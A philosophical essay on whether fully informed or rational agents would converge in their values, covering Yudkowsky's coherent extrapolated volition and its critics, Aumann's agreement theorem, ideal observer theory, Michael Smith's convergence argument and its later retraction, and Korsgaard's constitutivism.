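People might also agree on something dreadful. Yudkowsky imagines that 80 per cent of humanity turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refuses to rule this out in advance, because programmers who adjusted the procedure until it gave the result they liked might as well abandon it. Instead, he considers having a "Last Judge" who could approve or veto the predicted outcome but not change it. Arbital suggests giving this veto to the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project. Either safeguard might prevent a catastrophe, but each gives a few people's values a special role.

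Yudkowsky also saw a danger that people would become passive. He thinks they should work out their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated wishes for instructions. Otherwise they may one day ask and learn that asking is the only way they have left to find answers. He denies that the AI's conclusions would have any moral authority, and says he would not be obliged to change his mind if they differed from his own.

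Recent critics mostly object to the assumption that there is a single set of wishes to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) holds that people have the particular moralities of their own cultures, not a hidden goal they all share. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist discover that they share one coherent extrapolated volition. This seems to be Yudkowsky's story about al-Qaeda programmers, but in his version the two sides agree only on a procedure, not on what it will produce. The programmers still expect it to show everyone the truth of Islam.

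*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) makes a similar criticism, classing the proposal with views that treat disagreement as a mistake about something "true and deep". It grants that careful versions of the proposal are very uncertain about what our coherent wishes would be, but objects that they still give those wishes priority over what people want now. The criticism is fair to anyone who expects full agreement, but less fair to Yudkowsky, who thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand theory of value for everyone to discover, and said that people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

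*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner of its own but does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint. It proposes that AI systems start serving many people with different goals now. This avoids having to predict where everyone's reflection would end. But those people will still sometimes want incompatible things, and their present wishes include the mistakes that led Yudkowsky to propose extrapolating from them.

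*Position* (2026) makes the most direct attempt to limit the damage. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that extrapolated wishes could not override, and leaves room for different values above that minimum. For example, an AI that met the standard would not deceive people out of kindness, even if idealised human beings would approve. The argument for the standard is that almost any set of goals is easier to achieve with honest and competent help. But *Position* concedes that extrapolated wishes might not favour honesty in every case, and those are the only cases in which requiring honesty would make a difference. Defending the requirement in those cases means explaining why honesty matters more than what informed people would want.

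## What agreement among informed agents would consist in

Yudkowsky's AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but people can agree in one way and disagree in another. Suppose Ann and Ben are about to share a cake that has been cut unevenly. They may both believe that the left slice is larger, which is agreement in factual belief. They may agree about what each of them has reason to do, for instance that Ann has a reason to take the larger slice because she is hungry and Ben doesn't because he has just had lunch. They may both want Ann to have the larger slice, in which case they want the same state of the world. Or each may want the larger slice for themselves, in which case they want the same kind of thing but different states of the world.

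Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, uses a cake to separate the last two. If Ann and Ben both want Ann to have the larger slice, they have nothing to quarrel about, although only Ann wants the slice for herself. If each wants it for themselves, both could express their desire in the same words ("I get the larger slice"), and that is why they quarrel. Philosophers call the content of such desires *de se* ("about oneself").

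Suppose everyone accepts a theory like Williams's, on which a person's reasons depend on what that person would want after sound deliberation. As Sobel points out, they would presumably all agree about everyone's reasons once they were fully informed. They would agree that Ronnie, who loves dancing, has a reason to go to the party and that Bradley, who hates it, has a reason to stay away. But their own desires could still differ without limit. They would agree more fully if everyone wanted the same kind of thing for themselves, but even this might not be moral agreement, since each might want only their own pleasure.

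Agreement of any of these kinds can be vague or specific. Two people might both want to listen to music, or, in Sobel's example, they might both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, but a monk and a playboy could both say that. Anyone who predicts convergence should therefore say in advance how specific it will be. Otherwise they can answer every apparent disagreement by describing what the two sides want in vaguer terms.

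Agreement can also be partial or complete. Carlsmith's idealised selves, who all reject torturing cats but differ about other things, agree only partially.

Finally, who needs to agree depends on what the agreement is meant to show or do. Sobel thinks convergence shows what rationality requires only if it holds among all possible agents, however different they were to begin with. If only actual people counted, we could make ourselves right by killing everyone who disagreed. For other purposes, agreement among actual people is enough. Villagers who all want clean water can dig a well together without asking whether every possible rational being would want it.

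### Tastes and ideals

More information seems unlikely to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. The philosopher Michael Smith, who argues that fully rational agents would converge, replies that people's likings are part of their circumstances. Ann prefers beer and Ben prefers wine, but both may want to drink beer in circumstances where they prefer beer, and wine in circumstances where they prefer wine. They then agree about what to want for themselves in each situation, and order different drinks because their situations differ.

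The reply works only for preferences that people regard as tastes. In a passage Sobel quotes, Gibbard says he dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he liked it. He opposes cruelty unconditionally, though, and wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Gibbard calls preferences like this ideals. We can tell which kind a preference is by asking what the person wants for themselves in a situation where they no longer have it.

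People who currently want the same things can differ in this respect. Suppose neither Ann nor Ben wants to be cruel. Ann hopes that if she ever began to enjoy cruelty, something would stop her. Ben thinks that if he ever began to enjoy it, he might as well indulge himself. We could watch them for years without noticing the difference, but they disagree about what to want in a situation neither of them is in. The admirer of Rothko could also take either view. She might not mind the thought of losing interest in his paintings and going to the cinema instead, or she might want to keep visiting them even if they came to bore her.

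Sobel describes two ways all rational agents could agree about what to want for themselves in every situation. They could treat every preference as a taste, so that they all wanted to satisfy whatever preferences they happened to have. A follower of Hume could accept this, because it puts no limit on what those preferences might be. It would be much more surprising if they instead agreed about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and had the same ideals.

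Complete convergence would also require more than moral agreement. Some people want to dress fashionably even in situations where they would have no desire to look fashionable, yet they don't think others are immoral or irrational for dressing badly. Gibbard calls such ideals existential, because the person sees them as a choice about what kind of person to be, which rationality does not dictate. If convergence were complete, all fully rational agents would have to take the same view of fashion, and a man with this ideal would be wrong to think that rationality leaves the matter open. Since a fully informed person has no false beliefs, Sobel concludes that existential ideals would have to disappear. It is hard to see what information about clothes could have this effect. Partial agreement is more plausible, and disagreement about clothes would hardly matter if everyone agreed about cruelty.

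### Shared beliefs and different choices

Even complete agreement about the facts would not guarantee agreement about what to do. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, makes the reason clear. To evaluate an act, a person considers each state the world might be in, multiplies its probability by how much they value doing the act in that state, and adds up the results:

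EU(a) = p(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + p(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + …

Here p(s₁) is the probability that the person assigns to the first state, and u(a, s₁) is the utility, or value to that person, of doing act *a* in that state. A rational person chooses the act with the highest total. People with the same factual beliefs assign the same probabilities, but the theory allows their utilities to differ.

The best-known theorem about agreement concerns only probabilities. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proves that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone assigns before getting any private information, and a posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows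 that they know it, and so on.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Two people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each sees one toss. One sees heads and now thinks the next toss has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. The other sees tails and thinks the chance is 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may not agree immediately, but they will end up with the same figure if they keep revising their probabilities and telling each other the results.

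Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree, as in this game adapted from an abstract example of Aumann's. Someone picks a number from 1 to 4 at random, and Ann and Ben each estimate the chance that it is 1 or 4. Both know that Ann will learn only whether the number is above 2, and that Ben will learn only whether it is 4. The number is 1. Ann learns that it is 1 or 2, so her estimate is 1/2. Ben learns that it is not 4, so his estimate is 1/3.

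Ann can work out Ben's probability, because she knows that the number is not 4 and that he has learned this. Ben can work out hers, because each pair contains exactly one of the two winning numbers. So each knows the other's probability, and they still disagree. But Ben doesn't know whether Ann knows his probability, since if the number were 3, she would be unsure whether he had seen a 4. If Ann tells him that she knows his probability, he can rule out 3 and change it to 1/2.

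The proof assumes that Ann's and Ben's probabilities for the event are common knowledge. If Ann's is q, then she would have had the same probability in every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, whatever she had privately learned. Averaging over those situations must also give q, so q is the prior probability of the event given only what is common knowledge. The same argument applies to Ben, and since he has the same prior, his probability is also q.

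The assumption of common priors is strong. Aumann cites Harsanyi's view that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He admits that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities, which might count against this view, but adds that they may suspect each other of bias. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, examines four further assumptions that the proof uses but the theorem does not state, including that it is common knowledge that each person learns only true things.

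Fully informed people do not need the theorem, because they already know the answer. The theorem is interesting because it shows that people who know much less would also agree if they met its conditions. But it does not mention utilities. Ann and Ben could meet the conditions and agree on the probability that Ben would hate living by the sea, and Ann might still love the idea of living there herself. A popular essay, Edge's *The Convergence of Belief Change*, concludes from the theorem that however people rationally change their minds, everyone else will follow in the long run. The theorem does not support that conclusion if changing one's mind includes changing what one cares about.

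Suppose Ann and Ben must each decide whether they would build a dam. Both think it has a 0.2 chance of holding, and both value not building it at 0. Ann wants the electricity. Ben loves the valley the reservoir would cover, so he would dislike even a dam that held.

| | Value if the dam holds | Value if it fails | Expected value at 0.2 | Value once both know it will hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | −5 | −2 | 10 |
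| Ben | −3 | −5 | −4.6 | −3 |

Ann's expected value from building is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5), or −2. Ben's is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × (−5), or −4.6. Since not building is worth 0, both refuse. They then learn that the dam is certain to hold, and this information ends their agreement. Building is now worth 10 to Ann, so she builds, but it is worth −3 to Ben, so he still refuses.

Ann favours building whenever the chance p that the dam will hold is more than 1/3. Ben's expected value from building is −3p − 5(1 − p), or 2p − 5, which is negative for every possible p, so he would oppose building whatever he learned about the dam's strength. We don't need to compare the strength of Ann's wishes with Ben's, because all that matters is whether each of them prefers building to not building.

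Information can also end a dispute. Carl has the same utilities as Ann but thinks the dam has a 0.6 chance of holding, so for him the expected value of building is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5), or 4. He would build it, but Ann would refuse at first. Once they learn that it will hold, both build it. If they had learned that it would fail, both would have refused. Learning the facts settles this dispute because Carl and Ann disagreed only because of their different probabilities.

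The dam example assumes that the news changes only the probabilities. But information can also change intrinsic desires, and Ben might come to value the dam if he learned what electricity would do for the local hospital. So the example does not prove that fully informed people would disagree. Still, anyone who predicts that Ben would come to agree with Ann needs a reason to think that knowledge would move his utilities towards hers rather than hers towards his. Meanwhile, both can agree that Ann has a reason to build the dam and that Ben has a reason to refuse.

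### Whether impartial observers would agree

Ben cares about the valley partly because it is his home. Perhaps he and Ann would agree if they knew all the facts and also ignored their own stakes. Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) is the best-known defence of a theory that relies on such agreement. According to Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth holds that to call something right, for example, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions.

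Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly grasp what everyone involved is going through. He is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. Taliaferro (2005) explains in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* that the restriction to non-moral facts keeps the theory from being circular.

An observer who is both disinterested and dispassionate is impartial. Jaśtal (2007), in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, sets out Firth's definitions of these terms. A disinterested observer is not swayed by particular interests. A person has a particular interest in something if he wants it, believes it has a property that cannot be defined without a proper name or a word like "I" or "this" (such as being Ben's valley), and would want it less, or not at all, without that belief. A dispassionate observer cannot feel emotions that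 depend on who someone is, such as jealousy or personal hatred.

So the observer cannot object that the dam would flood Ben's valley, but he can object that it would flood a valley that forty families love, because that description does not refer to anyone in particular. Nor does he have to want everyone else to be impartial. Kawall (2006) notes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that an impartial observer could approve of people who favour their loved ones. Every ideal observer might approve of parents who put their own children first, even when this makes the parents want incompatible things.

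Brandt, who also accepted an ideal observer theory in his early work, objected that two such observers might still react differently, because "a normal human being" covers a wide range of people. One observer might be bold and another cautious. Both could know exactly how much the forty families would grieve and how much everyone else would gain from the electricity. They could have no personal stake and feel everyone's hopes and griefs equally keenly, and still weigh the loss against the gain differently.

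Firth could add a temperament to the list of traits, but he would have to decide which one. Jaśtal borrows an example from the Polish philosopher Włodzimierz Galewicz, who points out that normal people fear both death and suffering. An observer who fears death more may approve of a doctor who prolongs a painful life, while one who fears suffering more may disapprove. Firth could settle this by specifying the right amount of each fear, but then he would be making the kind of moral judgment the observer was supposed to make.

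On Jaśtal's reading, Firth would reply that observers who share the listed traits would also be alike in their other traits. Anyone with enough knowledge, fellow feeling and impartiality would fear death and suffering to the same, fitting degree. This is a bold psychological claim, and another of Brandt's objections makes it harder to assess. Brandt thought an omniscient being could never feel surprise, disappointment or anxiety, so its emotional life would be quite unlike ours. If he is right, we can hardly use what we know about normal human fear to predict what the observer would feel.

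Brandt supported his main objection with studies of other cultures, which he took to show that equal knowledge and detachment do not guarantee the same moral reactions. Firth answered that no such study could rule out that ignorance, self-interest or a failure to understand other people fully explained the differences. Jaśtal calls this a draw, because nobody can test the theory. When we imagine how an ideal observer would react, we are extrapolating from our own reactions.

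Leaving the dispute unresolved is worse for Firth than for Brandt, because Firth's formula requires every ideal observer to react in the same way. If one observer approves of the dam and another disapproves, neither reaction is shared by all ideal observers, so the formula implies that building the dam is neither right nor wrong. Brandt only has to show that such differences are possible, whereas Firth has to rule them out wherever he wants a moral answer.

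Brandt thought that in practice people apply the ideal observer theory by asking how they themselves would react if they were ideal observers. This makes the ideal observer much more like an idealised advisor who has become impartial. Ann's ideal observer might approve of the dam while Ben's disapproves, so the dam might be right by her standard but wrong by his.

Thomas Carson's 1984 version of ideal observer theory allows ideal observers to disagree, while Taliaferro argued in 1988 that there is no reason to expect them to. Carson also described an intermediate position, in which a moral question has an objectively correct answer if all ideal observers would agree about it, and otherwise does not. This fits the idea of partial convergence and doesn't require anyone to settle in advance how much agreement there would be. Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, calls a moral disagreement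 deep if it would persist even when everyone was fully informed and reasoned without error. He suggests that the dispute about eating animals that die instantly and painlessly may be deep, but he denies that deep disagreement by itself makes moral truth relative.

Ben-Moshe finds a similar intermediate position in the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, who thought people learn to judge themselves by imagining a well-informed and impartial spectator. Ben-Moshe distinguishes a spectator who applies one society's standards fairly from a universal one who can criticise those standards. Different societies may rightly have different manners, as in Smith's example of behaviour that would seem very polite in Russia but rude at the French court. But no society may practise slavery, because the universal spectator counts the slave's interests equally with the slaveholder's.

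To show how someone might come to see this, Ben-Moshe discusses John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Newton had lived among Africans and knew from experience that much of what people said in defence of the trade was false. He also came to imagine what it was like for the captives, many of whom had never seen the sea and feared that their captors would eat them. Ben-Moshe allows that Newton's conversion to Christianity may partly explain the change, and that not everyone would change this way.

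He also admits that his account assumes some commitment to impartiality. He thinks the assumption is modest, since even slaveholders believe that disputes between slaveholders should be judged impartially. But a slaveholder can believe this and, without contradicting himself, refuse to treat slaves impartially. Newton's knowledge and sympathy changed him, and they might change most people. If they did, that would be good evidence that human beings would partly agree, but much weaker evidence about all possible agents.

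In a dissertation, Michael Campbell (2018) describes a different observer, who is informed, rational and benevolent but "otherwise minimal". Firth's observer is otherwise normal, and his normal human temperament made Brandt's objection possible. A minimal observer might avoid the objection by having no temperament, and benevolence gives him something to care about. But including benevolence in the definition guarantees some agreement by excluding anyone indifferent to others. Two benevolent observers might still disagree about whether a small benefit to thousands of people could justify flooding the homes of forty families.

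## Michael Smith's argument that rational agents would converge

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that all fully rational agents would come to want the same things. His account of rationality does not require them to want anything in particular, unlike a definition of the ideal observer that includes benevolence.

What Smith calls the moral problem arises from three claims that each seem true but are hard to combine. The first is that moral judgments concern objective facts. The second is that there is some necessary connection between making a moral judgment and having a motive to act on it. The third is Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate anyone. If Ann's judgment that she ought to visit a sick neighbour is just a belief about an objective fact, it is hard to see why it should have any necessary connection with her wanting to go. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking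 the Moral Problem*, still regards this as the central problem about the nature of morality.

Smith's answer is that Ann's judgment is a belief about what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. If she believes that her rational self would want her to go, and she has no desire to go, her beliefs and desires do not fit together. The judgment therefore puts rational pressure on her to want to go. But the facts would not be objective in Smith's sense if Ben's rational self would want him to stay at home in exactly the same situation. So Smith needs their rational selves to agree. Put in steps, his argument is roughly this:

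1. If an act is right for people in certain circumstances, then they have a normative reason to do it in those circumstances.
2. What a person has a normative reason to do is what her fully rational self would want her to do.
3. Reasons do not depend on which desires a person happened to start with. So there are normative reasons only if all possible fully rational agents would want the same things for the same circumstances.
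4. All possible fully rational agents would want the same things for the same circumstances.
5. So there are normative reasons, and moral judgments can be true.

The first three steps are about what we mean by "right" and "reason". Whether anybody has a reason to do anything depends on the fourth. Dalsotto (2018), in *Is convergence in desires possible?*, says that either rational agents would converge or all our claims about normative reasons are false, a position that philosophers call an error theory. In 1994, Smith took the error theory seriously but was optimistic that rational agents would converge.

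### How deliberation might change intrinsic desires

Smith starts from Williams's account of good deliberation. Smith's fully rational agent has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. According to Sobel, Smith mainly adds that the agent is not depressed, apathetic or in some similar state, and that she wants her desires as a whole to be coherent and justified. As with other informed selves, her true beliefs cannot include beliefs about what is valuable. Hubin (1999) makes this restriction explicit in *Converging on values*.

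Smith thinks people change their intrinsic desires mainly by looking for what he calls a systematic justification of them. His model is reflective equilibrium, which Rawls described for moral beliefs. In that method, people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Someone who applies it to desires asks whether each desire fits with the rest, and whether some more general desire would make sense of several at once.

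Hubin gives an example of how this process could make people's desires converge. Two people each want their friends to flourish and have no similar desire about strangers. They find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so both come to want everyone to flourish. Neither wants this as a means to anything else, so the process has given each of them a new intrinsic desire.

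But Hubin doubts that a more unified set of desires is always better justified. Suppose he wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. He could unify his desires by wanting all the berries and neither citrus fruit, but it is hard to see what mistake this would correct.

Parfit made a similar criticism, and Smith replies that it shows at most that some intrinsic desires are free of this pressure. That is plausible, but we still need to know which ones. The two people in Hubin's example presumably felt some pressure because they thought their friends' happiness was worth wanting and could not explain why a stranger's happiness should be different. Few people think about oranges this way. If so, the pressure comes from beliefs about what is desirable rather than from the desires themselves. Hubin agrees that coherence is more clearly a virtue in values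 than in desires. But Smith cannot easily rely on this difference, because he explains what is valuable in terms of what rational agents would desire.

### Why reasons might require agreement

Smith has two main arguments for the third step. The first is that people can disagree about reasons. If I say there is a reason to do something and you deny it, we seem to contradict each other. But if reasons depended on each person's own informed desires, I might be talking about reasons-for-me and you about reasons-for-you. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, compares this to two groups with different codes of etiquette, who may both be right when one calls an act rude and the other calls it polite. Smith thinks reasons are more like logical implication. If I think one claim implies another and you think it doesn't, one of us is wrong.

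The second argument is that desires seem arbitrary if we could rationally have lacked them, and Smith thinks arbitrariness tends to undermine a consideration's power to justify anything. For the same reason, he thinks agreement among actual people isn't enough. In his 2024 paper, he imagines that everyone who exists wants only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement is accidental, because everyone might instead have wanted only something else, and then the moral facts would have been different.

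Sobel rejects both arguments. He replies to the first that Humeans can disagree about reasons. If Ann and Ben argue about whether Owen Wingrave has a reason to join the army, they are both asking what Owen would want after sound deliberation, and one of them may be wrong. The answer may differ for someone other than Owen, just as red wine affects different people differently, but it does not depend on who is speaking. Humeans may have to give up the idea that some reasons apply to all rational agents as such, but it does not follow that they must give up reasons altogether.

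Sobel thinks the argument about arbitrariness could mean two things. It might mean that people cannot take their desires seriously once they realise that they could rationally have lacked them, but many sincere Humeans still take theirs seriously. Or it might mean that such desires do not justify anything. Humeans deny this, so Smith cannot just assume it. Sobel would be no less rational if he preferred vanilla ice cream, but he prefers chocolate, and this seems to be all he needs to have a reason to choose it.

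Smith can treat this liking as part of Sobel's circumstances, as he does with a preference for beer or wine. Sobel counts this as a strength because it lets Smith deal with tastes about as well as Humeans can. But on this view Sobel's reason still depends on what every other rational agent would want. If Smith is right that there are no reasons at all without convergence, a man who learned that rational agents disagree would have to conclude that he has no reason even to avoid pain.

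Sobel finds it hard to take seriously the idea that disagreement about one matter would undermine our reasons about all others. He suggests that Smith should say only that each reason requires agreement about the matter it concerns. Then a dispute about fashion would not affect our reasons to avoid pain. Sobel would reject this version too, and it does seem too strong. My reason to go to the dentist surely doesn't depend on whether some possible rational being would want a toothache.

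### A parent's reason to save a child

Another difficulty, raised by Howard, is that some reasons seem to belong only to the person who has them. In Smith's own example, a man on a beach can save either two drowning strangers or his own drowning child. He has a reason to save people in general, but also a reason to save *his* child. A passer-by lacks the second reason but can agree that anyone would have it if their own child were drowning, so Smith sees no threat to convergence.

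Howard changes the case so that two parents each have a child in the water and there is only one life-preserver. On Smith's view, each parent has a special reason to save their own child. But Smith also holds that people have reason to do what it is desirable for them to do, and that what is desirable is desirable full stop, not just for one person. It seems to follow that the first child's survival is both more and less desirable than the second's. A bystander might avoid the contradiction by regarding the two outcomes as equally desirable, but neither parent sees it that way. If we call the parents biased, then fully rational parents would have no such preference, and Smith would have to take back the special reason he gave them.

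Smith could answer that the parents agree in the way two people do when each wants the larger slice of cake. Both accept that anyone in either parent's position should try to save their own child, although this leaves them pulling at the same life-preserver. Each outcome is then desirable only relative to one of the parents. Smith developed a notion of relative value in later work, but Howard doubts that it would give the parents reasons to act. He compares it to a case where a demon threatens to harm you unless you prefer one saucer of mud to another just like it. The threat gives you a reason to form the preference, but not to drink the mud. Howard admits that much more needs to be said about this argument. A parent's reason does look different, because it concerns the child rather than the benefits of having a certain preference.

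Howard's own solution is that aims themselves can be more or less desirable, and that how desirable an aim is can depend on how a person thinks of it. Suppose a trick of the light makes a mother believe that her own child and a stranger's child are both drowning, when her child is the only one there. Saving "my child" and saving "the stranger's child" would be the same event, but the first aim is more worthy of her desire. Howard thinks this aim is worthy in general, not just for her, and that the only reason other people cannot share it is that nobody else can think of the child as "mine" in the way she does.

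This would let Smith keep a single standard of desirability, since both parents could agree that both aims are excellent. Some of Howard's colleagues find it weird that a way of thinking about an event could make pursuing it more valuable, but he points out that we already accept something similar about desire, since someone can want to meet Superman without wanting to meet Clark Kent. The larger limitation is that Howard assumes it is good for parents to care specially about their own children. He shows how a parent's reason could be compatible with convergence, but this does not help to show that rational agents who cared nothing for their children would come to care.

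### What past agreement can show

Smith's main evidence for the fourth step is that moral argument tends to produce agreement. He thinks the best explanation is that people are converging on "a set of extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", meaning truths we can know by reflection alone. Dalsotto and Sobel both report three further supporting points from Smith. First, we tend to notice moral disagreement and overlook how much we agree, as when we share words like "courage" and "brutality", which both describe and evaluate. Second, people have settled disputes that once seemed as hopeless as ours, partly by arguing about them. Third, some disputes clearly persist because people have not reasoned about them properly.

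Sobel replies that much of this agreement had other causes. The successful arguments often contained factual mistakes or bad logic. Many were addressed to people who were in no position to object, or who had grown up with the same moral education and vocabulary. Some speakers were persuasive for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their arguments. Agreement reached in these ways is not evidence of what fully rational agents would think.

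For example, two people who both use "brutal" as a criticism already agree about a great deal, and argument may help them see it. But this does not show that argument could persuade someone who lacked the word and saw nothing wrong with the acts it describes.

Religion complicates Smith's case. He thought religious belief had held back moral reasoning, and that people would reason better as its influence declined. Sobel points out that religious authority also produced much of the moral agreement of the past. If informed people would not rely on that authority, the agreement it produced is little evidence of what they would agree on. Parfit thought non-religious ethics was still too young for anyone to predict whether we would all agree, which leaves convergence possible but gives us no reason to expect it.

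Sobel also explains what better evidence would look like. Smith would need a string of cases that meet three conditions:

1. People came to agree.
2. They agreed for the right reasons, mainly because of facts and logic and not because of force or guile.
3. They came from radically different cultures.

John Newton's change of mind about slavery only partly meets these conditions, because his religious conversion may have influenced him and he shared much of his moral vocabulary with the English abolitionists he joined. Sobel claims that Smith needs better cases and has not supplied them, not that none could ever be found.

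### Agents who start far apart

Even a long list of such cases would cover only human beings, while the fourth step is about all possible rational agents. Hubin thinks that if people did converge, it might be because they are human rather than because they are rational. Human beings may start with similar desires and may also naturally seek agreement with those around them, and a different kind of creature might do neither.

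Unlike some followers of Hume, Hubin thinks that information can change intrinsic desires as well as instrumental ones. He might love dangerous sports for their own sake and then learn that he is frightening his family. If he cares more about not frightening them, he has a reason to try to lose his taste for danger. Someone might even discover that his desire for his own happiness makes other people distrust him, and that their distrust makes him unhappy. He might then try to weaken the desire in order to be happier. In both cases, though, the information has its effect because of something the person already wants, so the same information may change two agents in different ways if they start with very different desires.

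Suppose one agent wants other people to flourish and another wants them to suffer and die, each for its own sake. Both learn all the facts and make their desires as systematic and unified as they can. The first might extend her concern to distant strangers, but the second might extend his malice just as consistently. Hubin sees no reason to think they would ever agree. There may be no human beings like the second agent, or they may all have other desires that could lead them to change their minds, but Hubin calls that a lucky fact about human nature, and Smith needs an argument that does not depend on such luck.

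Hubin adds that deliberation might drive people apart even if they start close together. Two people might begin with a slight disagreement about how progressive income tax should be. After learning all the relevant facts and thinking everything through, one might want a radically equal society and the other a free market with hardly any taxes. Smith has to explain why this could not happen to any two possible agents.

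Even people who start with the same desires may not converge. Hubin calls one set of desires an "admissible successor" of another if someone who starts with the second can reach the first without any rational error, just by correcting their beliefs and deliberating as Smith recommends. He thinks it almost certain that some sets have more than one admissible successor. Just as many theories can fit the same observations, several general desires can fit the same particular ones. Suppose a man wants to help his sister, who has lost her job, and his old teacher, who is ill. He could unify these desires by wanting to help people he is close to, or by wanting to help people in trouble. Both seem to make equally good sense of what he wants, but only the second extends to a stranger in trouble.

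If Hubin is right, even people who start with the same desires need not converge, just as Dana's two informed selves did not. This also casts doubt on the second step of Smith's argument, where he assumes that a person has only one fully rational self. Partial convergence is still possible. Both versions of the man want his sister to find work, and there could in principle be some desires that every possible agent would end up with. But the example of the agent who wants others to suffer makes it hard to believe that concern for other people is one of them.

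### Shinger and Shcanlon

In his 2024 paper, Smith calls his earlier attempt to vindicate morality a failure. He accepts that coherence and generality do not guarantee convergence, since people can have coherent, general desires for very different things. More information does not guarantee it either, because the information he gives rational agents is about the means to their ends. In 1994, he relied instead on a link between desires and beliefs about what is desirable. If an argument convinces someone that a thing is desirable, she ought to start wanting it. As moral arguments improved, people would give up beliefs the arguments failed to support, and ideal reasoners would eventually have the same beliefs and therefore the same desires.

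The problem, which Smith credits Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath with showing in a 2010 paper, is that the results of reflective equilibrium are only as credible as the premises people start from. Someone who starts with absurd moral beliefs and carefully makes them fit together may end up with beliefs that are coherent but still absurd. So Smith has to say which premises are credible enough for an ideal reasoner to start from.

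To show how hard this is, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each takes the other's premises seriously but finds what he considers good grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and wants as much well-being in the world as possible. Shcanlon becomes a contractualist and cares most that people act on principles they can justify to one another. Each has a coherent view and desires that fit it, and neither regards the other as an equally good judge of these questions.

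If ideal reasoners would all agree, then at least one of these two is not an ideal reasoner. The natural explanation is that whoever falls short started from mistaken premises about what is desirable. A value realist can say this, but Smith cannot, because on his theory what is desirable depends on what ideal reasoners would agree to want. Who counts as an ideal reasoner depends on whose premises are credible. If their credibility depended in turn on what is desirable, the explanation would be circular.

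In 1994, Smith tried to avoid this by excluding reasoners who showed group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never showed how to identify these faults without assuming which conclusions are correct. Suppose Shcanlon is the only contractualist in a department full of utilitarians. He may look arrogant for holding out against so many able colleagues if utilitarianism is right, but if it is wrong, he looks admirably independent and they look guilty of group-think. Some arrogance is easier to spot, such as refusing to listen to objections, but Shinger and Shcanlon have both listened carefully.

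The example shows that Smith had no good argument that ideal reasoners would agree. It does not prove that they would disagree, because he simply stipulates that these two do. The lack of an argument is a serious problem because, on his earlier view, there are no reasons at all unless ideal reasoners would agree. Smith says it is no surprise that some philosophers think his book supports an error theory. Dalsotto had already drawn this conclusion in 2018, arguing that without an independent standard for which desires are correct, disagreement is more likely than consensus.

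Smith has also changed his mind about the third step. He used to think that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently must be wrong about their own concepts, but he now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. He also no longer thinks that non-moral reasons require convergence. Rational people may choose very different lives because of desires they happen to have, and he now thinks this helps make it possible for people to decide how to live. Sobel had said something very similar about chocolate ice cream.

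Smith still thinks that moral reasons apply to everyone, whatever they want. McGrath has defended forms of moral realism that do not require ideal reasoners to agree about the moral facts. Smith replies that moral facts are supposed to let everyone get along by freely doing what they have reason to do, and that facts hidden even from ideal reasoners could not do this. He therefore still needs ideal reasoners to converge on morality, and he now hopes to show that they would by arguing that having certain desires is part of being an ideal agent.

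## Whether agency itself commits everyone to some values

Smith's new strategy is a form of constitutivism, the view that some ends or norms bind every agent because they are part of what it is to be an agent, or a good one. Chess also has norms that come from the nature of the game. Someone who moves her bishop however she likes is not playing chess, but she does nothing wrong unless she has a reason to play. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists have to derive the norms of rationality and morality from what makes something an agent, and also show that being an agent isn't optional in the way that playing chess is.

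If constitutivists succeed, they can deal with Hubin's agent who wants everyone else to suffer. His malice may be consistent, but they hope to show that certain norms apply to him simply because he acts, whatever else he wants.

### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

The best-known attempt to show that agency commits everyone to some values is by Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant. *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992) starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires. Clara longs to enter the convent, but she can ask whether her longing is a reason to enter. To act, she has to treat something as a reason, and what she treats as a reason depends on how she sees herself. As a believer, she has reason to pray, and as a daughter, she has reason to visit her parents. Korsgaard calls roles like these practical identities, descriptions under which people value themselves.

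Clara could stop being a believer, but she could not give up every practical identity and still have reasons to act. She needs one because she is human, in the sense that she can reflect on her desires and needs reasons to act on them. Her humanity is therefore the source of all her reasons. In a passage that Philosophy News reprints, Korsgaard concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all".

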